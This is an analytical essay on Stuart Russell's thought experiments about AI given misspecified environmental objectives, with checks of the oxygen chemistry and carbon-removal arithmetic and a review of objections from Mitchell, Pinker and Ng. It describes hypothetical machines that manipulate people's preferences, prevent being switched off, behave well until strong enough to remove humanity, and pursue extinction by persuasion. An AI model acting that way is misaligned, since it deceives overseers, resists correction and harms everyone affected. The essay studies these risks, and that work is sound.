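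The people who answer the machine also need to understand its question. Suppose it sends them a thousand-page chemical report, and half of those who would object to losing the oxygen miss the relevant page and approve the plan. Asking is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 − 0.1 = 4.8. This is still much better than acting immediately, so the machine asks, but there is now a 1 in 200 chance that people approve a plan that suffocates them. If everyone approved without reading, asking would be worth −0.2, which is worse than acting without asking.

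The machine has a reason to prevent this. A clear explanation that everyone understood would raise the value of asking from 4.8 back to 9.8, so it would be worth up to 5 units of extra effort. Russell and his colleagues study this kind of cooperation in a mathematical model called an assistance game. In the simplest version, a robot's job is to help a person get what she wants, but only she knows what that is. Russell said on the podcast that in the solutions to such games, the robot asks permission and the person tries to teach it her preferences.

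A machine that talks to people before they answer might also change their preferences. Russell remarks in the podcast that one way to satisfy people's preferences is to alter them "so that they're already satisfied". Instead of looking for a better process, the ocean machine might persuade people to accept a damaged sea. Russell doesn't think that forbidding machines to influence preferences would work, because even reading the *Financial Times* changes what people want. He says moral philosophers have no good answer yet to the question of which changes are acceptable.

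Finally, an ocean repair affects everyone, and people may disagree about it. Almost everyone would refuse to give up the oxygen, but a country that depends on fishing and one whose coral reefs are dissolving might disagree about process B. The machine could ask each country what it wants, but it would still have to decide which one to follow. In *If We Succeed*, Russell says researchers still have to work out how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person.

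## The carbon dioxide story: a repair that removes people

In October 2019, as his book came out, Russell published a New York Times article with a different environmental example. He imagines a superintelligent climate control system whose job is to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration, and asks what would happen if the system "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero".

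The climate machine's plan depends on removing people, because they burn the fuel that puts carbon dioxide into the air, whereas the ocean machine would succeed just as well if everyone survived.

### The article, the broadcast and the book

The story takes up one sentence of the article, and Russell doesn't explain how the system would reduce the population. Killing everyone would do it, but so would too few births over a long enough period.

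Russell went further on BBC Radio 4 the same month. Wells quotes him in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* as saying that the system figures out that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". Russell then considered what would happen if people ruled out any plan that kills someone. In Wells's paraphrase, the system might suggest that people have fewer children, or convince them to, and the population would still eventually reach zero.

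*Human Compatible* contains only the persuasion, and the machine's goal is to use less energy. Russell lists this among the "apparently benign" goals that people might give a machine. A machine that understood human psychology well could gradually guide people towards whatever satisfied its objective, for example by persuading them to have fewer children. "Eventually—and inadvertently", it would achieve what some anti-natalist philosophers hope for, which is that people stop having children so that humanity no longer damages the natural world.

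Russell seems to have told the carbon dioxide story mainly around the time the book appeared. His slides from early that year, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), illustrated the danger with Wiener's warning, King Midas and the observation that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Woodson (2020) interviewed him in New York the following February for the Carnegie Council, where he relied on Midas and the genie. A climate repair came up again in the Aventine interview, from about 2021, but the interviewer, Kurt Andersen, was the one who mentioned people not having babies.

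### From a carbon target to an empty planet

To get from a carbon dioxide target to the end of humanity, Russell needs five premises.

1. The objective counts only the concentration of carbon dioxide.
2. People emit carbon dioxide.
3. Removing people is the easiest way to restore the old concentration.
4. The machine can remove them.
5. Nothing else in its instructions forbids this.

The last premise adds to the first, because an objective that counts only carbon dioxide could still come with prohibitions. In Russell's radio version, the second step adds a prohibition on killing but doesn't change the objective.

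People emit carbon dioxide, but that doesn't establish that the concentration would return to its old level without them. The claim that removing people is the easiest plan needs more explanation, because the objective doesn't reward ease. A machine whose only objective concerns carbon dioxide has reason to choose an easy plan only if that plan is more likely to work or would work sooner.

Suppose the machine scores 1 if the carbon dioxide concentration returns to its preindustrial level and stays there, and 0 otherwise. It could build plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air, but this would have only an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, because people might burn fuel faster than the plants could compensate. Or it could remove everyone, which would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding if nobody prevented it. But people would try to prevent it, and if they succeeded, they would switch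 the machine off. Both percentages are invented.

If the machine has a 50 per cent chance of overcoming people's resistance, removing them has an expected score of 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5. Capturing carbon dioxide has an expected score of 0.8, so the machine builds the capture plants. If the machine becomes powerful enough to have a 90 per cent chance, the expected score of removing people rises to about 0.89, and the machine tries to remove them instead. It switches when its chance of success passes about 81 per cent. Engineers who had watched the weaker machine build capture plants for years would have had no reason to suspect it would do anything else.

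Russell makes a similar point about chess in his interview with Woodson. Chess programs stick to moving pieces because they aren't clever enough to discover that they could bribe the referee or hypnotise the opponent. A cleverer program would find ways of winning that have nothing to do with the board. People may therefore take good behaviour as a sign of a good objective when the machine just lacks better options.

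The target doesn't obviously require everyone to die, since hundreds of millions of people lived with preindustrial levels of carbon dioxide. But anyone the machine spared might start burning coal again or find the off-switch. If sparing one village lowered the plan's chance of success from 99 to 98 per cent, the machine would not spare it, because its score gives no weight to the villagers' lives.

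The article doesn't explain how a climate control system would overcome eight billion people. Russell argues there that relying on the off-switch is like planning to beat a superhuman chess program by playing better moves. This is a reason to expect people to lose, but it doesn't show what the machine would use against them. In the interview with Woodson, he suggests that if countries had built vast fleets of autonomous weapons, an AI system without a body might find it convenient to take them over. Russell still prefers to treat autonomous weapons as a separate problem, since they could kill huge numbers of people without being intelligent enough to take over anything.

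The ocean story depends on an unlucky coincidence, which is that the reaction the machine finds consumes the oxygen people breathe. People don't have to be the cause of the problem, since the reaction would use the same amount of oxygen if volcanoes had acidified the sea. The machine also doesn't have to compare getting rid of people with other plans, because its plan is about seawater. The carbon dioxide story doesn't depend on a coincidence like this, because people's connection to the problem is well known.

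On the other hand, its last premise is harder to believe. Someone designing a climate system is much less likely to forget to mention that people should survive the repair than someone writing an objective about seawater is to forget to mention oxygen. Even a tiny penalty would be enough in the example above. If the machine lost a billionth of a point for each person it killed, it would lose 7.7 points for killing 7.7 billion people, and the whole repair is worth only 1. Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, objects that a machine this intelligent would know better anyway.

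The second step described on the radio matters because the machine doesn't kill anyone. It persuades people to have fewer children, so the same penalty has no effect.

### Indifference that looks like hatred

In the article, Russell rejects the film plot in which a robot becomes conscious and decides to hate humans. A few paragraphs later, his own carbon dioxide example ends much as such a film might, and readers may mistake it for the same plot because the machine's plan is about people from the start. They are less likely to make this mistake with the ocean story, where the machine is working on the sea and people suffer from what it does to the air.

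People might also switch the machine off, which gives it a second reason to act against them. Russell writes in the article that such a machine would anticipate every way people might interfere and take steps in advance to stop them. An outside observer would find this hard to distinguish from a war. On the radio, Russell said that a machine pursuing the wrong objective becomes "in effect, an enemy of the human race", and a listener could easily miss the qualifier "in effect".

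One way to tell indifference from hatred is to ask what the machine would do if it had a better plan. Suppose engineers improve the capture plants until they have a 95 per cent chance of success. The machine with a 90 per cent chance of overcoming people would go back to building capture plants, because 0.95 is more than 0.89. The improvement would make no difference to a machine that hated people.

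A reader who calls the climate machine murderous still has a point, because its plan requires people to be gone. In this respect it resembles someone who poisons a rich uncle for the inheritance. The poisoner may feel no hatred towards him, but a court would convict them of murder because they meant him to die. The ocean machine's plan has no such requirement, so it is more like a factory owner who dumps waste in a river without caring who drinks from it. Both machines fit Russell's account, since neither bears any ill will.

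The calculation also involves no moral judgement about people. The result would be the same if they were entirely blameless and burned fuel only to keep warm.

### What a ban on killing leaves open

In the ocean story, successive prohibitions protect the oxygen, then the fish, then the seaweed. In the carbon dioxide story, the machine still scores better with fewer people after killing is banned, so it finds another way to reduce their number.

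Total emissions are the number of people multiplied by the average emissions per person. A machine can lower the number of people by increasing deaths or by reducing births, and the ban covers only deaths. The machine's owners would do better to forbid the result, for instance by requiring that the population never fall. This would rule out both killing people and persuading them not to have children.

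The machine would then have to lower average emissions per person, which is what most people who worry about the climate want. It might design cheap solar panels and better batteries, but it might also cut off the gas in winter or wreck the economy so that nobody could afford to fly. If the owners forbade these as well, they would be back to listing everything they care about. Still, their rule about the population would have prevented the extinction, so patching would have achieved something important. Patching works best when people can name and measure the result they want to avoid, as they can with a fall in population.

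Russell doubts that such rules can constrain an intelligent machine. In the interview with Aventine, he compares them to tax laws, which people have been trying to write for 6,000 years. Companies and rich individuals don't want to pay, so they hire clever lawyers who find ways around the laws. He concludes that the only solution is to design a machine that "wants to pay its taxes", meaning one whose objective doesn't conflict with what people want.

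The comparison is good, although Russell exaggerates when he says that tax laws have failed. Rich countries still collect about a third of their national income in tax, despite tax avoidance. A tax law is useful if it works on most people most of the time, and legislators can close a loophole after someone has used it, but a rule against ending humanity has to work every time.

### Persuading people to have fewer children

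The fewer-children plan is part of an argument that Russell begins much earlier in the book with social media, where algorithms get more clicks by making users more predictable. An algorithm's score depends on how people behave, so it can raise that score either by serving them better or by changing them so they are easier to serve.

Energy use also depends on how people behave. A machine could help people heat their houses with less electricity, or it could change the number of people who need heated houses. Russell notes that present click-maximising algorithms can't reason about human behaviour and don't even know that humans exist. If they can change people's preferences anyway, a machine that understood psychology should be much better at it. Russell told the World Economic Forum (2022) that hundreds of small nudges a day, sustained for long enough, can greatly change what a person believes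 and prefers.

The newspaper article puts the carbon dioxide story right after a passage about social media algorithms that manipulate human preferences, and presents it as a more severe case. But the sentence about reducing the population to zero doesn't mention manipulation, so most readers will probably imagine a massacre. It is also easier to believe that the machine could carry out its plan by persuasion, because it would need only the contact with people that phones and televisions already provide, not weapons or control of the atmosphere.

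The energy version makes it easier to see why the population would fall all the way to zero. If the objective is to use as little energy as possible, each reduction in the population improves the score, down to the last person. Russell presumably calls the extinction inadvertent because nobody chose it as a goal, but the machine still meets its objective by shrinking the population.

The plan would be slow. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and 7.7 billion people would take about 33 generations to die out, or roughly a thousand years at 30 years per generation. If nobody had any more children, the last people would die in about 120 years. The plan therefore suits an objective without a deadline. It would be much less useful to a machine told to restore carbon dioxide levels within 30 years, because most of the original population would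 still be alive by then.

The plan would also be hard to notice because it is slow. Couples in Japan and Italy have been having too few children to replace themselves since the 1970s, without a superintelligent machine persuading them. If a machine lowered the average elsewhere from 2.3 children to 1.9, demographers could explain the drop in many ordinary ways, such as the cost of housing or better access to contraception. Each couple would have the number of children it wanted, so it would have no reason to complain.

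This raises the question of whether anyone has been harmed. If people freely decide to have small families, a shrinking population is not obviously a disaster, and some of them may like the extra space. Russell's example is disturbing because the machine gave them the preference for its own purposes. Anyone who objects to the plan has to say that people's preferences before the persuasion matter more than their preferences after it, or at least that machines shouldn't be free to change them in this way. The ocean story avoids this difficulty because people don't want to suffocate.

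Russell's remedy is for the machine to ask first. On the podcast, he imagines an uncertain machine asking whether people mind if it turns "the oceans into sulfuric acid" while it fixes the climate. Andersen raises the case in which the machine wipes out humanity by making everyone stop having babies, and Russell agrees that the same reasoning applies. The machine knows that people want to prevent climate change, but it doesn't know what they think about "the existence of a future human generation", so it has a reason to ask.

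The answer depends greatly on when the machine asks. Suppose a woman of 20 wants three children and would be horrified by a plan to empty the planet. After 20 years of gentle persuasion, she has no children and thinks that humanity has probably gone on long enough. A machine that asks her at 40 can report that she approves. Uncertainty about the objective prevents this only if the machine also treats the persuasion as something she might object to, and asks her before starting it.

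The machine can't ask future generations whether they want to exist, because they don't exist yet. In the article, Russell writes that machines should serve the objectives of all eight billion people alive and also of "generations yet unborn". But if the machine persuades everyone to stop having children, those generations will never exist and will have no preferences for it to violate. Any objection has to come from living people who want humanity to continue, and the machine has to hear that objection before it changes their minds.

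## Whether the chemistry and the climate arithmetic hold

The physical claims in Russell's two stories don't hold up against published figures as Russell states them. One is that people would suffocate if the air lost a quarter of its oxygen, and the other is that removing people would restore the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide.

### How much oxygen people need

The body's oxygen supply depends on the partial pressure of oxygen, which is the part of the air's pressure that comes from oxygen. Oxygen makes up 20.95 per cent of dry air, so its partial pressure at sea level is 0.2095 atmosphere. *Aeromedical Transport of Critically Ill Patients*, a literature review, gives this as 160 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) out of a total of 760. Losing a quarter of the oxygen would leave 0.157 atmosphere, or about 120 mmHg, which is the partial pressure of oxygen in ordinary air at about 2,400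 metres.

Airline passengers breathe slightly less oxygen. US rules allow cabin pressure to fall as low as atmospheric pressure at 8,000 feet (2,438 metres). According to *In-Flight Hypoxemia in a Tracheostomy-Dependent Infant*, that is 564 mmHg, of which oxygen provides 118.

The air inside the lungs contains less oxygen than the air outside because water vapour and carbon dioxide take up some of the space. To calculate the oxygen pressure in the lungs, the review subtracts 47 mmHg for water vapour from the total pressure, multiplies the result by the fraction of oxygen in the air, and then subtracts 50 mmHg for a normal level of carbon dioxide.

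- Sea level today: 0.21 × (760 − 47) − 50 = 100 mmHg.
- Sea level after the ocean repair: 0.167 × (720 − 47) − 50 = 62 mmHg.
- An airline cabin at the legal limit: 0.21 × (564 − 47) − 50 = 59 mmHg.

The second line uses a total of 720 mmHg because the lost oxygen accounted for 40 mmHg. The remaining 120 mmHg of oxygen is 16.7 per cent of 720.

Healthy people tolerate this for much longer than the "several hours" that Russell gave them in the World Economic Forum interview. *Nociception testing during fixed-wing ambulance flights* reports measurements from 25 flight nurses and doctors in ambulance jets with a cabin pressure close to the legal limit. Their blood carried 97.6 per cent of the oxygen it could hold on the ground, 92.9 per cent once they reached cruising altitude and 93.6 per cent shortly before they descended. *Oxygen Saturation in Relation to Flying Altitude* gives a lower range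 for healthy passengers, 85 to 91 per cent, which is still far from suffocation. A paper in *Digital Health* describes a traveller who tracked his blood oxygen on 96 flights, the longest of which lasted nearly 14 hours. Millions of people spend their whole lives at such altitudes, in cities such as Mexico City, at about 2,240 metres, and Bogotá, at about 2,600.

The repair would still kill many people. As the pressure drops, blood oxygen falls slowly at first and then much faster. People with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) start closer to the point where it falls quickly. *Effects of Altitude on Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Patients* describes a study that divided such patients into four groups by their blood oxygen on the ground and their other illnesses. In the healthiest group, 30 per cent needed extra oxygen in flight, compared with 83 per cent in the sickest. Several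 hundred million people have COPD, and after the ocean repair they could not return to normal oxygen levels as passengers do when they land.

People who live at high altitude would also be in danger. Losing a quarter of the oxygen is like climbing a little over 2,000 metres from wherever you are. La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, would have as little oxygen as there is now at 5,800 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. Its inhabitants would have to move down quickly.

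| Oxygen lost | Oxygen pressure left at sea level | Where ordinary air has about this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 mmHg | Sea level |
| A quarter | 120 mmHg | 2,400 metres, or an airline cabin |
| Half | 80 mmHg | 5,500 metres |
| Two-thirds | 53 mmHg | The summit of Everest |
| Four-fifths | about 30 mmHg | Outside an airliner at cruising altitude |

*Post-flight confusion* calls the pressure outside an airliner "incompatible with life", but a smaller loss would kill most people. At a loss of two-thirds, according to the equation, the lungs would contain almost no oxygen unless people breathed much harder. Breathing harder lowers the carbon dioxide in the lungs, which makes room for oxygen. A few climbers survive on Everest this way after weeks of preparation, but most other people would lose consciousness within minutes. A loss that killed most people over several hours would therefore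 probably lie between a half and two-thirds, and Russell's figure of a quarter is much too small.

The oxygen loss might be worse near the coast at first, because the reaction takes its oxygen at the surface of the sea. The sea covers 71 per cent of the planet, so if the whole loss fell on the air above it, that air would lose about 35 per cent of its oxygen. That is still not enough to suffocate people in a coastal town. The reaction could do so only if it removed oxygen from the lowest layer of air faster than the wind could replace it.

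### What it takes to repair the sea

Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic by reacting with it to release hydrogen ions (CO₂ + H₂O → H⁺ + HCO₃⁻). A lower pH means more hydrogen ions. The pH of the surface ocean has fallen from about 8.2 to about 8.1 since the Industrial Revolution. The pH scale is logarithmic, so this small change means about a quarter more hydrogen ions.

Adding alkalinity, the capacity to neutralise acid, can reverse acidification. An alkali such as magnesium hydroxide supplies hydroxide ions, which turn dissolved carbon dioxide into harmless bicarbonate: OH⁻ + CO₂ → HCO₃⁻. The reaction consumes no oxygen gas. Companies are already testing this method on a small scale to make the sea absorb more carbon dioxide from the air.

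The method is slow because it needs so much alkali, so an AI trying to act fast would have good reason to look for a quicker one. People have released roughly 700 billion tonnes of carbon since 1850, and *What's climate change really doing to the ocean?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) puts the ocean's share of emissions at about a quarter. That is about 175 billion tonnes of carbon, or 1.5 × 10¹⁶ moles. Neutralising it would take about 440 billion tonnes of magnesium hydroxide, roughly a hundred times the world's annual cement production by weight.

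But a quicker repair would not need much oxygen either. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of gas, of which 3.7 × 10¹⁹ are oxygen. To use up a quarter of that oxygen, about 9 × 10¹⁸ moles, Russell's reaction would have to consume some 600 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide that the sea has absorbed. If it used one for one, the atmosphere would lose 0.04 per cent of its oxygen. People would not notice, since walking up one flight of stairs reduces the oxygen pressure by a similar amount.

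Some reactions use oxygen and produce an alkali. Magnesium metal, for example, burns to form magnesium oxide, which makes water alkaline. Each molecule of oxygen used this way neutralises four of carbon dioxide, so the whole repair would take only 0.01 per cent of the oxygen. However, the sea contains no magnesium metal, and a catalyst cannot supply any, because it only speeds up reactions that could already happen without it. The machine would do better with a catalyst that made chalk and limestone on the sea floor dissolve faster, which would neutralise acid without using up oxygen.

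### The catalyst that would make nitric acid

Chemists have long known of a reaction between the air and the sea that would use up oxygen on the scale Russell describes. Nitrogen, oxygen and water can combine to form nitric acid: 2N₂ + 5O₂ + 2H₂O → 4HNO₃. Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall are usually credited with the remark that one must hope nature never finds a catalyst for it. Their thermodynamics textbook dates from 1923, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Lewis (2024).

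The University of Oxford's *The Rates of Chemical Reactions* explains that only the large amount of energy needed to start the reaction prevents it from happening. Without that barrier, the reaction would remove all the oxygen and much of the nitrogen from the air, and "the oceans would become a solution of dilute nitric acid".

Krissansen-Totton, Bergsman and Catling (2016), in *On Detecting Biospheres from Chemical Thermodynamic Disequilibrium in Planetary Atmospheres*, confirmed that the air and the sea are out of balance in this way. They calculated how much energy the atmospheres of several planets would release if all their ingredients reacted to equilibrium. Most of the Earth's total comes from nitrogen, oxygen and liquid water coexisting instead of forming nitrate, which is more stable. Living things maintain this imbalance, so astronomers might look for a similar one on other planets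 as a sign of life.

Russell's machine is told to raise the ocean's pH, however, and this reaction would lower it. If it used a quarter of the oxygen, it would produce 9 × 10¹⁸ × 4/5, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ moles of nitric acid. In the 1.3 × 10²¹ litres of the ocean, that is about 5.5 thousandths of a mole per litre. The sea's existing alkalinity could neutralise less than half of it. The rest would lower the pH to about 2.5, close to that of vinegar, and kill nearly everything in the water.

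The resemblance to Russell's story is still striking, especially because the Oxford page is also about an environmental repair. It describes the search for a catalyst to remove smog-causing nitrogen oxides from car exhaust, and includes a warning that chemists had better make sure the perfect catalyst doesn't also speed up other reactions of nitrogen. Russell may have known some version of the remark, but the resemblance is not evidence that he did.

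### The atmosphere without people

If everyone vanished, as in the plan Russell (2019) imagined in the New York Times, emissions from fuel would stop almost at once. But that would not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air, which is now at about 430 parts per million (ppm), compared with about 280 before industrialization.

MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, compared 18 computer models of what happens when emissions suddenly stop. In the main experiment, emissions stopped after people had released 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, when the atmospheric CO2 concentration had nearly doubled. Over the next 50 years, the concentration fell by an average of 76 ppm (52 to 91 ppm across the models), less than a third of the earlier rise. It fell fastest in the first few decades and then kept falling slowly for centuries.

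The fall slows down because different parts of the Earth absorb carbon at different speeds. Plants and the surface of the sea respond within years, while the deep ocean takes centuries. *Implications of "peak oil" for atmospheric CO2 and climate* (2007) uses a formula for the percentage of emitted carbon dioxide still in the air after t years:

18 + 14e^(−t/420) + 18e^(−t/70) + 24e^(−t/21) + 26e^(−t/3.4)

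After 100 years, the terms add up to about 34 per cent. After 1,000 years, 19 per cent remains, nearly all of it from the first term, which doesn't shrink. If all 700 billion tonnes of carbon that people have released had stayed in the air, the concentration would have risen by about 330 ppm. Nineteen per cent of that is 63 ppm, so a thousand years after the last person died, the concentration would still be about 343 ppm.

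Forests would grow back on much of the abandoned farmland and remove carbon from the air, but MacDougall and colleagues' figures leave this out because they kept land use fixed in their experiments. *Scientific Case for Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change to Protect Young People* (2011) estimates that deforestation has released about 100 billion tonnes of carbon, plus or minus 50 billion. If new forests took all of it back, the CO2 concentration after a thousand years would be about 335 ppm instead of 343. The difference is small because the sea would release some carbon as the forests removed it from the air.

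The machine's starting date also matters. According to the same paper, if emissions had stopped in 2015, the carbon dioxide concentration would have fallen to 350 ppm by the end of this century. If they stopped 40 years later, it would not reach 350 ppm until after 3000. Russell sets his machine at an unspecified future date, when there may be more carbon dioxide to deal with. Over many thousands of years, the weathering of rocks would remove the remaining excess.

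One recent calculation is much more favourable to Russell's machine. *Variations of atmospheric 12CO2 and 13CO2 from the year 1000 to 2024* (van Wijngaarden and Happer, 2026) predicts that once fossil fuel emissions stop, the excess over 280 ppm will shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every 60 years. Today's excess of 150 ppm would then fall to 28 ppm after a century and 5 ppm after two, and the plan would work. The model fits the past, but emissions grew fairly steadily then, and during steady growth a model with a single decay rate can match the record about as well as one with several. The two kinds of model differ mainly in what they predict after emissions stop. The single-rate model also leaves out the fact that seawater loses capacity to absorb carbon dioxide as it becomes more acidic, which is why other models predict that so much will stay in the air.

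Removing people would do even less for the temperature. Russell said on the radio, in a passage Wells quotes, that the purpose of restoring carbon dioxide levels was to get the climate "back into balance". In the models that MacDougall and colleagues compared, the average temperature 50 years after emissions stopped was almost the same as when they stopped. The cooling from less carbon dioxide roughly cancelled the warming from an ocean that was absorbing less heat. The IPCC's *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter by the United Nations' climate science panel, adds that stopping all pollution would first warm the planet by a few tenths of a degree, because the air would lose sulphate particles that reflect sunlight.

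On most estimates, getting rid of people would not restore the preindustrial level within any period that a planner would care about, so it is not the "easiest way" to do it. The machine would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air whether or not people were there. The air now holds about 320 billion tonnes of excess carbon, and the sea would release more as the concentration fell.

People could still be an obstacle to the machine. They now emit about 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which over 50 years would add 550 billion tonnes to the amount it has to capture. A machine that gave no weight to human lives might kill people first and then build its capture plants without interference. But cheap clean energy would also stop most of the emissions, and nobody would try to switch the machine off for providing it.

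### Whether the details matter

Russell could reply that the stories are parables about omitted variables, not chemistry papers, and that a parable needs a harm readers understand at once. The reaction could use two-thirds of the oxygen if a quarter is not enough, or release a poison if oxygen is the wrong substance. Russell makes this kind of substitution himself when he moves from the oxygen to the fish and the seaweed. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he says it is hard to predict how a machine would end life on Earth, and suggests that it might suck the heat out of the atmosphere so that people would "freeze to death in 20 minutes". Ruling out one method does not rule out the others, and a machine that knows more chemistry than people do might find one that no critic would think of.

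This reply is right about the size of the loss. If two-thirds of the oxygen were lost instead of a quarter, people would suffocate, and Russell's points about omitted variables and patching would stand. His mistake is also a small example of his own argument that people are bad at foreseeing the results of a chemical repair.

The reply is less convincing about the reaction. An omitted variable goes to an extreme only if something links it to the objective, as extra production linked the unsold bottles to the factory's score. In the ocean story, Russell assumes that restoring the pH uses up oxygen. That is fair in a parable, but it gives a doubtful reader no evidence of how common such dangerous links are in real repairs. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty either, because even a new catalyst can't make the sea and the air react in a way that their chemistry doesn't allow.

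Sulphate pollution is a better example of a real link between a fix and a harmful side effect. A machine told only to clean these particles out of the air would also warm the planet. The harm would be far smaller than mass suffocation, but a designer concerned only with lung health could easily overlook it.

Changing the machine's goal would fix the carbon dioxide story better than changing the substance. If the goal were to end human emissions, removing people would achieve it almost immediately, however long the existing carbon dioxide stayed in the air. The energy version in *Human Compatible* already works this way, because the machine doesn't have to wait for the sea to absorb anything.

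## The objection that a clever machine would know better

Even if the science in these stories were corrected, many people would still doubt them, because they think a machine clever enough to re-engineer the atmosphere would surely understand that the people who built it want to live. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Steven Pinker both make this objection, but they start from nearly opposite views of how intelligence relates to goals.

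### Two versions of the objection

Mitchell's *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019) responds to Russell's New York Times article and his book. She quotes the carbon dioxide story and points out that its machine would have vast general abilities but no humanlike common sense. She doubts that such a machine is possible, because human intelligence is a "strongly integrated system" in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. She also suspects that many apparent weaknesses of human thought are part of what makes people intelligent.

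Mitchell concludes that nobody will be able to insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine. The machine would develop its objectives along with the rest of its intelligence, through contact with human society and culture. It would pursue them with "the common sense, values and social judgment without which general intelligence cannot exist".

She also doubts that a machine could combine human understanding with the speed of a computer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Neurons calculate quickly, but people can't use them to add up a grocery bill. Early language models partly support his view, since they ran on extremely fast chips and still got long multiplication wrong. But models can now do arithmetic quickly by writing and running a short program.

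In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay from the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker considers an AI whose goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and which might flood a town without caring about the people who drowned. Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they rely on two premises he finds absurd. The first is that people would be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. The second is that the machine would be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet make "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker says engineers couldn't forget to install the ability to balance conflicting goals, because that ability "is intelligence", and so is the ability to work out what a speaker means.

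Elsewhere in the essay, Pinker separates intelligence from motivation, which Mitchell thinks belong together. He argues that people who fear a robot uprising confuse the two, and that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". This is a good answer to films about power-hungry robots, but it weakens his answer to the dam story. If the two are separate, a machine could work out exactly what the engineers meant and still not pursue it.

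Mitchell doesn't have this problem, since she thinks a machine would acquire values as it becomes intelligent. But that is a much bolder claim, and she admits she can't prove it.

### Understanding people and serving them

Russell replies to Pinker and to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article that draws on a chapter of his book. The article came out before Mitchell's but also bears on her argument. Brooks had written that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding how it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the machine may well understand this, but the problems involve things that people care about and left out of its objective, so they are "none of its concern".

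Understanding people better would improve the plan of Russell's climate machine without changing the plan's goal. The machine could know that people want to live and use this to predict how they will resist, just as a con artist takes his victims' money by understanding what they want.

Russell also cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Russell says that making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't mean it will start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

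These replies defeat the claim that understanding alone would make a machine safe, but they don't establish that anyone will build a machine that understands the whole world and has an objective that counts only carbon dioxide. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible in principle, so Mitchell could accept it and still maintain that the only practical way to make a machine so knowledgeable is to raise it on human culture, which would give it human values too.

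Her argument also has a gap. Even if a machine needs values to be intelligent, those values might not be benevolent. Some people start wars despite having common sense, values and social judgement.

Besides his point about understanding, Pinker makes a separate one about testing. He trusts what he calls the culture of safety, and notes that deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. Russell objects that the same culture produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. He adds that a safety culture works only because people point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them, as he is trying to do with AI.

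Pinker's figures also come from many accidents, most of which killed only a few people. Governments and engineers used the statistics to improve their rules and designs. This kind of patching can't help with an accident that kills everyone.

Testing a machine in advance is more promising, but the results can mislead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal other than the intended one but behaves well throughout training and testing. The difference shows only after people put the system to use. Contrary to Pinker's premise, engineers could therefore test a machine carefully and still release a dangerous one.

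Pinker has a stronger argument when he says that a machine would need people's help to gain control of the physical world. Somebody has to build its processors, power supply and robots. Russell starts his stories with a machine that can already treat a whole ocean, without explaining why people gave it so much power before they had reason to trust it.

### The fossil-fuel industry as a machine

In a Financial Times article by John Thornhill, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Russell compares the fossil-fuel industry to an AI system. He says people gave it the "fixed objective of maximising its profit", "and it has won". He describes the industry as a machine with human components that has "outwitted the rest of the human race".

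The comparison works well as a reply to Mitchell, whether or not Russell intended it as one. An oil company has plenty of common sense and social judgement, because it consists of people. Its managers know that other people want a stable climate, and many of the managers want one too. The company may keep expanding production anyway, because a manager who turns down a profitable oil field is likely to lose the job to someone who won't. The people inside a system can therefore understand the harm, and even regret it, without the system changing what it does.

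But the fossil fuel industry's customers wanted the fuel to heat their homes and drive to work, so much of the damage came from people getting what they paid for, not from the industry outwitting them. The industry's managers also have ambitions of their own, whereas Russell's machine has only the objective that people give it.

People can also change what a company finds profitable. Thornhill mentions carbon taxes, which make companies pay for damage they would otherwise ignore. Suppose an oil field earns 30 dollars of profit for every tonne of carbon dioxide its oil releases. A tax of 50 dollars a tonne turns this into a loss of 20 dollars, and a company that cares only about profit closes the field. The tax puts the omitted variable into the company's objective. But companies often lobby against such taxes, and their lobbying is a better parallel to the machine that resists correction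 than the pollution is.

### Ng's experiment with GPT-4

In December 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, tried a scenario much like the carbon dioxide story on a real model. Ng was already a sceptic who had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell had replied that the better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

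Ng describes the experiment in his newsletter, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a function, a command the model can choose to run, that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He then told GPT-4 that humans are the biggest cause of carbon dioxide emissions and that it should reduce those emissions. He tried many variations of the prompt, but GPT-4 never ran the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign to raise awareness of climate change. Ng concluded that the chance of an AI wiping people out by accident, while pursuing "an innocent but poorly specified goal", seems "vanishingly small".

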